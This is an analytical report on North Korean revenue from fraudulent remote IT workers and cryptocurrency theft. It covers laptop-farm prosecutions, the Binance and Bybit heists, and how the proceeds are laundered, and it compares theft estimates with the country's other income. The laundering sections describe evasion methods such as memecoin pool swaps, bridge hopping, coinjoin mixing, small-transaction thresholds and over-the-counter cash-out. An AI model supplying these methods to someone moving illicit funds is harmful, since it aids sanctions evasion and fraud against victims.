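The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (April 2026) describes how Kejia Wang of New Jersey managed a network of these farms. In 2023 he travelled twice to China to discuss the scheme with people there, including a former classmate he knew was North Korean. He then supervised at least five facilitators in the United States, who kept hundreds of company computers in their homes. Zhenxing Wang, also of New Jersey, hosted some of them.

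The two men set up shell companies, including Hopana Tech, that had no employees or business of their own. The companies made the IT workers look like staff of legitimate American firms. The companies' bank accounts received millions of dollars from employers, and much of that money then went abroad.

Between about 2021 and October 2024, the group used the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. The scheme brought in more than $5 million and cost the employers at least another $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other losses. Federal agents searched eight locations in October 2024 and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang pleaded guilty. A judge sentenced Kejia Wang to 108 months in prison and Zhenxing Wang to 92, and ordered them to forfeit a combined $600,000. Eight others charged in the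 case are still at large.

The $5 million that the Justice Department describes as revenue for the North Korean government is probably total wages, before anyone took a share. The department appears to have counted revenue this way in two smaller cases. Employers paid about $250,000 to workers who used Matthew Knoot's laptop farm in Nashville and about $943,000 to those in a scheme involving Erick Prince of New York. *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* puts the revenue for North Korea at more than $1.2 million, roughly the sum of those wages, even though the workers had paid Knoot and Prince $104,100 for their help.

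Christina Chapman of Arizona took part in a scheme that brought in about $17.1 million from 309 companies. A judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that photographs from the 2023 raid on her house show laptops, each labelled with the associated company and stolen identity. Court documents cited by SecurityWeek allege that she also sent 49 computers abroad, including to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

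### The FBI's notice of October 2026

In a notice published on 13 October 2026, the FBI said that North Koreans were paying the IT workers' helpers to "perform a growing variety of identity and location obfuscation tasks", according to Volz in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*. These helpers appear on camera, attend meetings and ship packages. Some take urine tests or give fingerprints in the worker's place. When an employer asks for a drug test, the person who takes it may therefore be a helper in the United States rather than the worker.

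According to Fakti's *FBI*, a Bulgarian summary of the notice, the North Koreans look for recruits with money problems and invent reasons for needing help. One may claim to be a Chinese citizen living temporarily in the United States, another an Eastern European displaced by the war in Ukraine. They also spread laptops across more addresses so that the operation can survive the discovery of one farm.

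The same day, American officials announced that the FBI had dismantled more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas in September. They reported seizing 187 devices, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Makes Progress in Dismantling N. Korean IT Worker Fraud* (2026). That is fewer than five per farm, which fits the FBI's point about spreading the devices out. Agents warned the Texas facilitators but did not arrest them, partly because the FBI wanted to act quickly. CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped with the operation, said it had found an average of two new cases a day that month, so many farms probably remain.

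Prosecutors also unsealed charges in Ohio against 14 people over a scheme that ran from 2019 to 2025. Volz describes ten of them as North Koreans based in China, while the National Law Review calls them Chinese nationals. The table compares this case with the others. The averages are approximate because most of the totals are minimums.

| Case | Companies | Money from employers | Average per company | Prison sentence |
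|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 309 | $17.1 million | $55,000 | 102 months |
| Kejia and Zhenxing Wang | over 100 | over $5 million | $50,000 | 108 and 92 months |
| Ohio defendants | over 70 | over $3 million | $43,000 | none yet |
| Prince | 64 | $943,000 | $15,000 | 18 months |
| Knoot | 4 | over $250,000 | $63,000 | 18 months |

Full-time American programmers usually earn far more than $50,000 a year. The averages therefore suggest that many of these jobs were short or part-time, and that workers had to keep finding new ones or hold several at once. The MSMT found one worker in Laos who was employed by at least three American companies in June 2024.

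### Receiving the funds

A worker also needs somewhere to receive his pay. He may use a facilitator's bank account, a shell company, or an account with Payoneer, PayPal or Wise in another person's name. The MSMT describes a woman in Argentina who ran more than 20 Payoneer accounts for two IT workers. She paid the people whose names were on the accounts, most of them Argentines, and helped the workers pass security questions and identity checks. Payoneer told the MSMT that it had closed the accounts.

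The money usually moves quickly to someone with no obvious connection to the job, often in China. Payment companies can look for this pattern, and employers can watch for staff who avoid direct deposit or ask to be paid through a third party's account.

Some workers have turned to cryptocurrency because Western payment companies closed their accounts and blocked their wages. They may get someone else to buy PayPal's stablecoin, then exchange it for USDT or USDC. The MSMT thinks they probably keep these transactions below about $5,000 to $6,000 a day to avoid attention.

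### One worker's pay

According to the MSMT, IT workers overseas earn an average of $10,000 a month, which is also the minimum monthly quota for each worker. One manager in Russia, however, set some targets as low as $3,500. The best workers can earn up to $100,000 a month.

The facilitator might keep $1,000, leaving $9,000 to send abroad. A 10% fee is plausible, since Knoot received about 6% of the wages in his case, Prince about 9%, and the Wangs and their fellow facilitators about 14%.

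The MSMT says workers must give half their income, or $5,000 in this example, to the North Korean organisation they belong to, although the share varies. The worker may keep as little as 5% to 10% of the original wage, or $500 to $1,000. The remaining $3,000 to $3,500 would go to superiors, partners and others. The government also takes at least 5% to 10%, but it is unclear whether this comes out of the organisation's half or is an extra charge.

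North Korean state bodies would therefore receive roughly half of what the employer paid, and perhaps somewhat more. The MSMT says the organisations above the IT teams, several of them involved in weapons work, spend some of the money on construction and consumer goods rather than weapons.

### How much they earn in total

The MSMT estimates that North Korea earned $350 million to $800 million from IT workers in 2024, slightly less than the year before. The US Treasury put the figure at nearly $800 million, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The two estimates may not be independent, because the United States belongs to the MSMT. The UN's older estimate was up to $600 million a year, according to Fortune (2025).

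The MSMT's total is hard to reconcile with its other numbers. Its counts imply 1,450 to 3,200 IT workers at home and abroad. If each earned $10,000 a month, they would bring in about $174 million to $384 million a year. Earning $800 million at that rate would take almost 6,700 workers. There may be more workers than the MSMT counted, or they may earn more than it thinks. The total comes from an unnamed member state, while the average wage comes from press reports. Until someone explains the difference, the lower end of the MSMT's range for the total looks more plausible than the upper end.

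The five court cases in the table add up to about $26 million over several years, less than a tenth of the MSMT's lowest estimate for 2024 alone. They are good evidence of how the scheme works, but they cover too little of its claimed size to confirm or refute the estimates.

38 North, the research site whose analysts found the animation server, has also reviewed the MSMT's work. *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* credits the team with giving a more concrete sense of the workers' numbers and income. It puts typical earnings at $3,500 to $10,000 a month, but the lower figure seems to come from that one manager's targets in Russia. If typical pay were that low, the total would be even harder to explain.

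38 North's main criticism of the financial evidence is more persuasive. The MSMT describes many ways of moving wages but doesn't show how they connect, so outsiders can't check the total by tracing payments. In one of the MSMT's own examples, a North Korean technology company in Russia converted more than $2 million into cryptocurrency through a helper in Vietnam, but its IT workers had directly earned less than 15% of that. Treating the whole sum as IT wages would overstate them almost sevenfold.

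### When a job becomes a way in

An IT worker gets a laptop, a password and often the source code when he starts the job. In the Wang case, someone working with the group used this access to take files from a California defence contractor, including technical data under American export controls.

Some workers steal money directly. In March 2024 a North Korean developer working on the online game Munchables changed its code and took ether worth $62.5 million. The thieves struggled to move it to another blockchain because the fast services limited each transfer to 3 ether and the official route took 14 days. They cashed out only about $6,000 and returned the funds the next day. American prosecutors also charged four North Koreans with taking more than $900,000 in cryptocurrency from two companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

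Extortion tends to come after a worker loses his job. Fired workers used to recommend their other personas to the company in the hope of being rehired. Since late October 2024, Mandiant has seen more of them threaten to publish a former employer's data or give it to a competitor. The FBI warned about this in *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025), and its October 2026 notice added that some had threatened former managers and their families. Fired workers have less to lose by making threats because they no longer have wages at risk. Employers who discover an IT worker should therefore cut off his access before they confront him.

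38 North says the MSMT treats IT workers too much as an extension of the hacking groups and doesn't make clear whether the workers' main purpose is to earn money or how closely they work with hackers. The Munchables theft supports this criticism, since the thieves knew how to program the game but not how to launder the proceeds. However, the two groups overlap somewhat, as workers at one animation studio had contact with known hackers and used many of the same facilitators.

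The MSMT's figures suggest that IT workers make most of their money from ordinary work. They stole about $23 million over 21 months, far less than the MSMT's lowest estimate of their earnings for 2024 alone. Even if that estimate is several times too high, they earn much more from their jobs than from stealing from their employers.

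## How stolen cryptocurrency becomes spendable money

Thefts bring in cryptocurrency, whereas an IT worker's wages usually arrive as ordinary money in somebody's bank or payment account. Investigators publish the addresses holding the stolen coins within days so that companies can refuse to handle them. Before North Korea can spend most of the coins, someone has to hide their origin and find a buyer who pays in yuan or dollars.

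The MSMT describes the usual process in nine steps. The hackers swap the stolen tokens for a few major coins, mix them, move the value to Bitcoin, store it, and sometimes mix it again. They then move it to the Tron blockchain and exchange it for the stablecoin USDT. Finally, they sell the USDT to a trader, who pays ordinary money into bank accounts the hackers control. The order varies, and the hackers sometimes skip steps.

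### Swapping tokens

Thieves need to make the first swaps quickly, because the companies that issue stablecoins can freeze them. No company can freeze bitcoin or ether. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers made memecoins to launder stolen crypto* gives this as the likely reason the Binance thieves moved as much as they could into those two coins, which they can hold for as long as they like. They exchanged about $786 million of stablecoins before the issuers stopped them, according to Voice of America's *КНДР конвертувала у біткоїни понад $200 млн викраденої з біржі Binance криптовалюти*, a Ukrainian-language account of Elliptic's findings.

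Much of this trading takes place on decentralised exchanges, which are programs on a blockchain that hold pools of two coins and let anyone swap one for the other without a company checking who they are. An ordinary swap hides very little, because the ledger shows, for example, that an address put in a stablecoin and received ether, and an analyst can then follow the ether.

The thieves can also use a pool to break the direct link between two sets of wallets. In early November they used a blockchain called NEAR to create six memecoins, which are joke tokens that people buy only to speculate. Some of their wallets bought the memecoins from a pool with stolen NEAR coins, while others sold memecoins to the same pool for NEAR. The wallets that collected the NEAR "look like ordinary traders who have sold a token at a profit", according to Elliptic, quoted in The Block's *Binance hack launderers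 mint homemade Elon Musk, animal memecoins* (2026).

Elliptic still detected the scheme, which handled about $430,000, while more than $40 million in stolen NEAR stayed where it was. After the Bybit theft, launderers had used a homemade token in the same way to move around $24 million. Elliptic thinks the extra trades slow investigators down but don't stop them, since every transfer is still public. However, a few hours may be enough to move the coins again before anyone flags the wallet.

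### Moving to another blockchain

When someone sends coins across a bridge, the trail stops on one blockchain and resumes on another. To follow them, an analyst looks for a withdrawal on the second blockchain that matches the deposit in value and time. This is manageable for one transfer but much harder for thousands at once, many of them split into odd amounts.

The Binance thieves relied heavily on volume, using more than 20,000 wallets and making at least 65,000 transactions within about a week of the theft, or roughly one transaction every ten seconds. Elliptic attributes this pace to standard automation software. Voice of America reports that by 9 November they had exchanged about 150 million of the stolen XRP, mostly for bitcoin. Including the proceeds of other swaps, they had gained about 3,000 bitcoin, worth some $225 million.

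They then began moving the ether. The Block's *Binance hack laundering ramps up as $149 million in bitcoin mixed* (2026) describes transfers of about 488,000 ether, worth $860 million, out of five wallets. Most of it went only to new addresses. About $70 million went through THORChain, a network that exchanges coins on one blockchain for coins on another, and came out as bitcoin, which the launderers mixed within hours.

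The MSMT says that launderers made extensive use of cross-chain aggregators in 2024 and 2025. These services compare bridges and exchanges and automatically choose a route by price, speed and fees, so a launderer may never learn which bridge handled the coins. So if a service is on a list of those North Korea has used, that doesn't show that the launderers chose it, let alone that its owners helped them.

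The MSMT's list of such services includes Binance and Bybit. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists found that launderers had moved about $900 million in ether stolen by North Korea into five Binance accounts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Evidence Suggests Binance Involved in Laundering Over 1 Trillion Won*. Large exchanges attract both launderers and thieves because they hold a lot of coins. Launderers can more easily sell a big deposit there without moving the price.

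### Mixing

A patient analyst can follow the trail left by swaps and bridges, but mixing is meant to leave several equally plausible trails. The Binance launderers have mostly used coinjoins, in which several people combine their bitcoin payments into one transaction.

Suppose Ana has a stolen bitcoin, and Ben and Carla have one bitcoin each. They create a single transaction, called a coinjoin, that takes one bitcoin from each of their addresses and pays one bitcoin to each of three new addresses. Anyone can see the transaction on the ledger, but the three payments are equal, so the ledger doesn't show which new address is Ana's. An investigator following the stolen coin now has three candidates. If each of those coins then goes into a separate coinjoin with two strangers' coins, the investigator has nine.

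Mixing works only if enough of the coins aren't stolen. If two of the three coins put into a mix are stolen, an exchange has good reason to refuse all three that come out. A thief can easily hide one bitcoin among other people's coins, but hiding hundreds of millions of dollars is much harder because the stolen coins may make up a large share of the mix.

By 9 November, the Binance launderers had mixed only about 130 bitcoin, worth $10 million, through coinjoins. By 20 November the total was at least 2,310 bitcoin, or $149 million, about 90% of it mixed since the Tuesday of that week. UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack*, which relays a CoinDesk report, gives a higher total of at least $247 million. This may be a later count, since the launderers were mixing tens of millions of dollars a day, but neither report explains the difference.

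Nearly all of these coinjoins went through one coordinator, known only as Kruw, who works with software called Wasabi Wallet. A coordinator arranges the joint transaction but never holds the coins, so the police could not recover the money by raiding Kruw. Elliptic's founder, Tom Robinson, also noticed that more and more of the mixing happened at certain hours of the day. He thinks the hackers may be handing the money to professional launderers in China, but says the timing alone isn't enough to tell.

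For ether, the launderers used Tornado Cash, the pooling service the attackers had used before the theft. Starting on 8 November, they sent it about 7,000 of the stolen ether, worth $15 million. Investigators can sometimes trace money through such a service. In 2022 they followed some of the money from the Ronin theft through Tornado Cash to 86 accounts at Binance, which froze them and recovered about $5.8 million, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Recovers Stolen, Disguised Crypto Loot From Mega Hack*. That was less than 1% of what the thieves had taken.

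### Selling to over-the-counter traders

The hackers then usually go to an over-the-counter trader, a broker who exchanges cryptocurrency for ordinary money directly, outside a public exchange. Most of the traders they use are in China. The hackers send the trader USDT, and he keeps some of it as his fee and separately pays yuan into an account they choose.

The sale hides the money better than most of the earlier steps because it leaves two unconnected records. The blockchain shows the USDT reaching the trader, and a bank's records show yuan arriving from an apparently ordinary Chinese account holder. Tracing firms can follow the coins to the trader, but investigators need bank records, seized messages or an informant to show who received the yuan.

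The hackers avoid stablecoins for months, then buy USDT just before the sale, probably because traders prefer a coin that holds its dollar value. They limit their risk by holding it only briefly.

The clearest published examples are quite old. The MSMT says that in early 2019 Wu Huihui, a Chinese trader, exchanged millions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency for yuan and paid the yuan into accounts that North Koreans controlled. Cheng Hung Man, an associate in Hong Kong, used front companies to get round banks' checks. The US Treasury sanctioned both in 2023. The MSMT also links two wallets used by Wang Yicong, who traded on a platform called Paxful, to four thefts between 2021 and 2024. These are governments' accusations, and the MSMT reports no convictions.

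Some hackers have their own bank accounts. One had three cards on UnionPay, China's main card network, from two banks and all in the same Chinese name. The MSMT lists eighteen banks that North Koreans and their helpers have used, including China's four largest. It says its members have repeatedly provided China with names, account numbers and other details since 2023, and that China never indicated that it had acted on them.

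Some buyers are outside mainland China. Huione Pay, a Cambodian payments company, handled at least $37.6 million stolen from DMM Bitcoin and three other victims, according to the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. A North Korean with close ties to the Reconnaissance General Bureau regularly met a Huione Pay official in person. Three MSMT members complained to Cambodia in late 2024, and the central bank then refused to renew Huione Pay's licence, but the company kept operating. In October 2025 the United States cut the company's parent group off from the American financial system.

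The Bybit theft was so large that North Korea had to find more helpers. A broker in Russia cashed out at least $60 million, some of it from Bybit, and one in Hong Kong had handled over $100 million of the Bybit money by April 2025. *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026), from the British defence research institute RUSI, warns that the proceeds can now pass through organised crime groups, couriers and cash. If so, a growing part of the trail isn't recorded on any blockchain.

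### The Binance and Bybit money after the thefts

The table compares the two thefts. The Binance figures come from Elliptic, as reported by The Block, Voice of America and UA.News. For Bybit, the frozen share comes from Voice of America, and the state of the money in September 2025 is from the MSMT.

| | Bybit, February 2025 | Binance, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taken | about $1.46 billion | about $6.43 billion |
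| Frozen or seized | about 3% | $2.85 billion (44%) |
| Still in theft-linked wallets | probably none by September 2025 | $2.35 billion on 20 November 2026 |
| Passed through coinjoins | no figure | at least $149 million or $247 million |
| Turned into ordinary money | probably all the rest by September 2025 | little |

If you subtract the frozen coins and the coins still in theft-linked wallets from the total in the Binance figures, about $1.2 billion is missing. Much of that gap is probably due to falling prices rather than spending by North Korea. Elliptic valued the stolen coins at the time of the theft and the remaining ones three weeks later. Bitcoin lost about 18% in between, judging by the dollar values that these reports put on the thieves' coins, and ether fell about as far. A fall of that size across all the unfrozen coins would come to about $640 million, or about half the gap.

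Coinjoins may account for another part, if Elliptic stops counting a coin as theft-linked once the launderers have mixed it. Fees, hurried sales at poor prices and coins that Elliptic has lost track of would also account for some. Robinson still thinks very little has become cash.

By 20 November, the thieves had not moved any of the 18,720 bitcoin they took directly from Binance. They had used other stolen coins to buy bitcoin and were mixing that instead. They may be keeping the original bitcoin until fewer people are watching, since nobody can freeze it in the meantime.

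### Why issuers froze so much more this time

The difference between 3% and 44% mostly reflects what the hackers stole. At Bybit they emptied a wallet of ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. At Binance, stablecoins made up 54% of the haul, or about $3.5 billion. The thieves swapped $786 million of that before it could be frozen, leaving about $2.7 billion. Gulf News' *Binance wins $6.5 billion asset-freezing order from Abu Dhabi court* reports that Tether and Circle froze $2.7 billion immediately after the breach. On these figures, the issuers froze nearly all the stablecoins that the thieves hadn't yet exchanged.

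The issuers' speed mattered because the thieves were selling stablecoins as fast as they could. But a similar response to the Bybit theft would have saved little. It may also save less than 44% next time, because thieves who noticed how the Binance theft went could target a wallet holding bitcoin or ether, or prepare more swaps to run at once.

After the Bybit theft, the hackers laundered about 499,000 ether in ten days, but cashing out took months. The MSMT reported that all the stolen funds had probably become ordinary money by September 2025, but this finding comes from a single unnamed member state and can't be literally true if companies had frozen 3%. The Russian and Hong Kong brokers together handled at least $160 million, equal to about 11% of the theft, though some of the Russian broker's share may have come from other thefts. There is little public evidence of who bought the rest.

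### The Abu Dhabi freezing order

On 18 November 2026 the courts of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial zone with its own legal system, granted Binance a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion. It forbids the unidentified thieves from moving or selling the stolen assets. Coin Insider's *Binance Reports $6.5B Worldwide Freezing Order* explains that the figure is the order's scope and that Binance has not disclosed how much it has recovered. Some headlines nevertheless made the order sound like a recovery.

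The order has no direct effect on the thieves' own wallets, because the Bitcoin network will carry out any transfer signed with the right private key. The court let Binance serve legal notice by sending blockchain transactions to the suspect addresses, with text in English, Korean and Chinese. But Coin Insider's *Court Allows Blockchain Notices in Binance Recovery Case* notes that a recorded notice doesn't prove that anyone read it, or stop whoever holds the keys from moving the coins.

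The freezing order is more useful against everyone else. It comes with a list of about 26,000 addresses, which Binance's lawyers will keep updating, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi court grants Binance $6.5-billion freezing order to recover stolen assets* (2026). An exchange that receives coins from a listed address knows that a court considers them stolen. An over-the-counter trader who buys such coins risks losing them when he tries to resell them, so will probably offer less for them.

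The court made separate orders about assets that companies had already frozen. The orders cover 18 companies, including Circle, none of which is accused of wrongdoing. Binance wanted the orders partly because some firms will not release frozen coins without a court's permission. Tether, which froze about $1.5 billion, is not one of the 18 and is dealing with Binance directly. In the United States, the Justice Department has obtained court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the money that Tether and Circle froze.

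The court set another hearing for 1 December. Coin Insider says the hearing was to decide whether the injunction over the stolen assets should continue, while UA.News says it was to consider transferring the assets the 18 companies had frozen. Coin Insider adds that nobody has independently confirmed the outcome, so it is unclear whether the orders have returned any money to Binance.

### Why stolen value is not yet revenue

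Headlines report the market value of stolen coins on the day of the theft. North Korea's revenue is the amount that reaches an account it can spend from, which is smaller for several reasons.

When thieves steal coins that someone can freeze, freezing usually causes their largest visible loss. They also risk a fall in price for as long as they hold the coins. The bitcoin that left Binance on 29 October was worth $1.47 billion that day and about $1.2 billion by 20 November, though the thieves had not moved any of it. Prices can also rise, so a thief who waits may end up with more than he stole. But because he has to launder slowly, he can't choose when to sell as freely as an honest owner can.

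The trader's discount then comes off whatever is left, and it is the hardest loss to estimate. The MSMT says that traders take a cut but not how large it is, and no reliable figure seems to have been published. The trader and the hackers agree on the price in private, and it probably depends on how dirty the coins are, how many the hackers need to sell and how urgently they need money. If the discount were 10%, the $2.35 billion in theft-linked wallets would bring in about $2.1 billion. At 30%, it would be about $1.6 billion. Both figures are illustrations, and they ignore fees, further freezes and what the launderers and couriers charge.

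A few sellers accept stablecoins directly, which lets North Korea avoid the discount on those purchases. But most of the money reaches it late and reduced in value. If the Binance proceeds follow the same course as the Bybit proceeds, North Korea will receive most of them in 2027, so an estimate of its 2026 income should include very little of the $6.43 billion.

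## How much is taken, and how it compares with North Korea's other income

Nobody outside North Korea knows exactly how much its hackers have stolen. Published totals are estimates of the gross value taken from victims' wallets, at prices on the day of each theft.

Shortly before it closed, the Panel of Experts was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks from 2017 to 2023, worth about $3 billion, according to SecurityWeek's *UN Experts Investigating 58 Suspected North Korean Cyberattacks*. The MSMT has since listed individual thefts up to September 2025. Chainalysis publishes a total every year. Finance.ua's Ukrainian article *Хакери з КНДР викрали криптовалюту на $7,4 млрд у 2026 році* gives Chainalysis's figures for earlier years, and Asia Times reprints its findings for 2025. TRM Labs has published several counts, including *TRM on the North Korea Threat* (2024), *Category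 deep-dive* on the 2024 thefts, and *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, which came out the day after the Binance theft.

| Period | Counted by | Total | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2023 | Panel of Experts | about $3 billion | 58 suspected attacks, still under investigation |
| 2022 | Chainalysis | $1.65 billion | thefts it links to North Korea |
| 2022 | TRM Labs | $850 million | thefts it links to North Korea |
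| 2023 | Chainalysis | $660 million | thefts it links to North Korea |
| 2023 | TRM Labs | about $700 million | thefts it links to North Korea |
| 2024 | Chainalysis | about $1.34 billion | thefts it links to North Korea |
| 2024 | MSMT | at least $1.19 billion | 31 thefts attributed with high certainty |
| 2024 | TRM Labs | nearly $800 million | attacks attributed with at least moderate confidence |
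| 2025 | Chainalysis | at least $2.02 billion | thefts it links to North Korea |
| January–September 2025 | MSMT | at least $1.65 billion | nine thefts attributed with high certainty |
| All years to the end of 2025 | Chainalysis | at least $6.75 billion | a lower bound |
| 2026 to 30 October | TRM Labs | $7.4 billion | all of the Binance theft, including frozen coins |
| 2017 to 30 October 2026 | TRM Labs | about $12.8 billion | 100 incidents |

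### Why the counts differ

For 2024, the highest estimate is about two-thirds larger than the lowest. One reason is that analysts must decide how sure to be before they blame North Korea. TRM's standard for that year sounds looser than the MSMT's, which should make its total larger, but its total is about $400 million smaller. The two must either mean different things by certainty or have different evidence. Different decisions about a few thefts could produce a gap of that size, since those from DMM Bitcoin, the gaming platform PlayDapp and WazirX account for 70% of the money on the MSMT's list.

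The estimates for 2022 are even further apart, with Chainalysis's almost twice TRM's. South Korea's spy agency gave a lower estimate than either. In December 2022 it said that North Korean hackers had stolen about $1.1 billion in virtual assets over five years, according to KJZZ's *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). That is less than Chainalysis's estimate for 2022 alone.

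Some early totals may have been too high. TRM Labs' *Inside North Korea's Crypto Heists* (2023) argued that the $3 billion estimate then in circulation probably included several large thefts by others, and counted just over $2 billion in five years. By March 2024, TRM's own total was nearly $3 billion. New thefts explain about $500 million of the increase, because the earlier count included only $200 million for 2023. The rest may come from including 2017 or from TRM later attributing some older thefts to North Korea.

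The recorded value of stolen coins can also differ from what the hackers get for selling them. A total for several years adds up coins valued at very different prices, and hackers who kept bitcoin from 2018 could now sell it for far more than the value counted in the total. For a little-traded token, the recorded value is too high, because selling a large amount at once pushes the price down.

The main counts omit many small thefts. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* attributes 79 incidents to North Korean hackers in 2025, while the MSMT lists nine for the first nine months. But the report's total for the year is $2.06 billion, only slightly above Chainalysis's, so the missing incidents matter more for judging how active the hackers are than for estimating their revenue. The report also credits the independent researcher Taylor Monahan with a list of 263 incidents since 2016, worth $6.75 billion.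 Chainalysis gives exactly the same total for a slightly different period, so the figure probably shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Analysts also differ in how they count recovered money. The MSMT's list for 2024 leaves out the $62.5 million that the Munchables thieves returned. TRM includes the whole Binance theft in its 2026 total, although companies froze nearly $2.7 billion of it. Subtracting the frozen money would reduce the year's total from $7.4 billion to about $4.7 billion. The security firm CertiK gives losses both before and after deducting frozen or returned assets. For October, it deducts $3.03 billion, leaving $3.47 billion (Frances, *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026*). CertiK's figures cover all thieves, not just North Koreans.

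The estimates for 2025, at least, seem to agree. The American diplomat Jonathan Fritz told a UN meeting that the year's total was probably more than $2 billion, and called the MSMT's count "a conservative low-end estimate" (Korea JoongAng Daily, *North Korea likely stole over $2 billion in cryptocurrency last year*, 2026). But Chainalysis helped the MSMT compile its list, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

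### How one theft can dominate a year

Bybit accounts for 89% of the money on the MSMT's list for 2025. The other thefts on the list brought in about $186 million in nine months, much less than the total of about $884 million for 2024 excluding DMM Bitcoin, the largest theft that year. Chainalysis's total still rose by 51% in 2025.

A single theft also dominates 2026. Binance accounts for 86% of TRM's total for the year, and the Bitget, Drift and KelpDAO thefts account for nearly all the rest. Since 2017, five of TRM's 100 incidents have produced $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion total. The other 95 averaged about $39 million each.

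Averages have the same problem. *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites a Chainalysis finding that the average loss per suspected North Korean attack rose from $50.65 million in 2021 to $185.65 million in 2026. The Taiwanese article *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (品傳媒, 2026) points out that reports of these figures don't specify whether they include Binance.

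Chainalysis's total of about $13.24 billion for 2021 to October 2026 almost certainly includes the Binance theft. It is at least $6.5 billion more than Chainalysis's total for all years to the end of 2025, and according to Frances, thieves of every nationality took only $2.38 billion in the first ten months of 2026 if Binance is excluded.

If the 2026 total is about $7.4 billion, an average of $185.65 million implies around 40 attacks. Without the Binance attack, the other 39 average about $27 million, roughly half the 2021 average, and North Korea's share of everything stolen in 2026 falls from about 85% to about 44%. These calculations are rough because they combine figures from different counts, but they show that a typical North Korean theft has probably not become larger.

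The largest thefts have grown, from about $620 million at Ronin in 2022 to $1.46 billion at Bybit and more than $6 billion at Binance. This may reflect greater skill, larger targets or luck, and three thefts are too few to tell which. They are also a poor basis for a forecast, because North Korea could steal less than $1 billion in 2027 if no very large attempt succeeds, even if its hackers are as skilled as before.

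### Income from labour, trade and Russia's war

The table below sets theft beside other income. Several of the estimates cover different years, and some may overlap.

| Source of income | Period | Estimate | Gross or net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency theft | 2025 | about $2 billion | gross, before freezes and laundering costs |
| IT workers | 2024 | $350 million to $800 million | unclear |
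| Manual labourers abroad | 2025 | $450 million to $800 million | apparently the state's share of their earnings |
| Recorded exports of goods | 2025 | $470 million | gross, before the cost of materials |
| Support for Russia's war | 2022 to late 2026 | $22 billion | apparently gross, and probably partly paid in goods |

The theft figures don't subtract the cost of the hackers. South Korea's military estimates that North Korea's cyber force has about 8,400 people, according to CNA's *How hacking became a key weapon for sanctions-hit North Korea*. But the state can pay most of them in won, so their wages probably use up little of the foreign money they bring in.

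The estimate for labourers looks high beside the MSMT's other figures. The MSMT says that a North Korean labourer in Russia earns an average of $7,500 a year, that wages in China may be as low as a fifth of Russian wages, and that the state takes 80% to 90%. If every worker earned the Russian average, the state would receive at most about $684 million with the highest headcount (101,280) and about $240 million with the lowest (35,600). The MSMT may have included fees that employers pay on top of wages. It may also have counted some IT workers, who earn far more, in which case adding the estimates for labourers and IT workers would count some money twice.

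North Korea's recorded exports are small. The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, puts them at $470 million in 2025, led by processed feathers, wigs, and toys and sporting goods, according to Herald Business' *North Korea's economy grows at 3%-plus rate for 3rd straight year* (2026). Lee Ho-ryung of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses gave CNA a slightly lower figure, $420 million to $430 million. The bank puts imports at $2.66 billion, so North Korea had to cover a gap of about $2.2 billion with other income, credit or aid.

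Arms sales to Russia are the least certain item and may be the largest. The MSMT refers only to "billions of U.S. dollars' worth" of weapons sales in 2024, which suggests at least $2 billion. The Korea Times reports an estimate, without saying who made it, that supporting Russia's war has brought North Korea $22 billion in foreign income since 2022, an average of nearly $5 billion a year. That total covers more than weapons, since North Korea has also sent troops.

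Russia may also have paid for much of this in kind. Analysts cited in CNA's *North Korea growth topped 3% for third straight year in 2025* (2026) say that North Korea receives food, energy and military technology as well as financial support. Russian fuel may free up money that North Korea would have spent on fuel elsewhere, but North Korea can't use it to pay a Chinese parts dealer. Cash payments of $5 billion a year would be almost twice the value of all North Korea's recorded imports, which is some reason to doubt that Russia pays that much in cash. However, some purchases go unrecorded, and the state may be saving part of the money.

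### Comparisons with national income

News reports often compare the Binance theft with the size of North Korea's economy, but their figures vary widely. Lee told CNA it was about one-sixth of annual national income, while The Korea Times put it at 22% of gross domestic product (GDP). Much of the variation comes from differing estimates of GDP. North Korea publishes no official statistics, so the Bank of Korea estimates the size of the economy from intelligence and trade data.

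TRM's figure of $6.36 billion for the theft is 19% of the bank's estimate of gross national income ($33.8 billion), which uses current prices and includes earnings from abroad. This is probably the most suitable comparison for a theft valued in current dollars. The same figure is 24% of the bank's estimate of real GDP in 2025 (about $26.6 billion), which strips out price rises since an earlier year, and 39% of the UN estimate of 2023 GDP used by Finance.ua ($16.45 billion).

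All three comparisons understate how much the theft could matter. Most of North Korea's national income is food, electricity, government services and other things that North Koreans produce and use at home, which the state can't exchange for foreign parts. The Binance theft was worth more than 13 times the country's recorded exports in 2025. Without the frozen coins, it was still worth more than seven times those exports at the prices on the day.

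### How much hard currency North Korea has in total

The MSMT says cryptocurrency theft provided about a third of North Korea's foreign currency revenue in 2024. If that third is the $1.19 billion the MSMT counts as stolen that year, the country's total foreign currency revenue was about $3.6 billion. The MSMT thinks this was probably more than the country earned before the tougher sanctions of 2016 and 2017. It also says theft made up a larger share in 2023, even though the hackers stole less that year, because North Korea earned less from Russia then.

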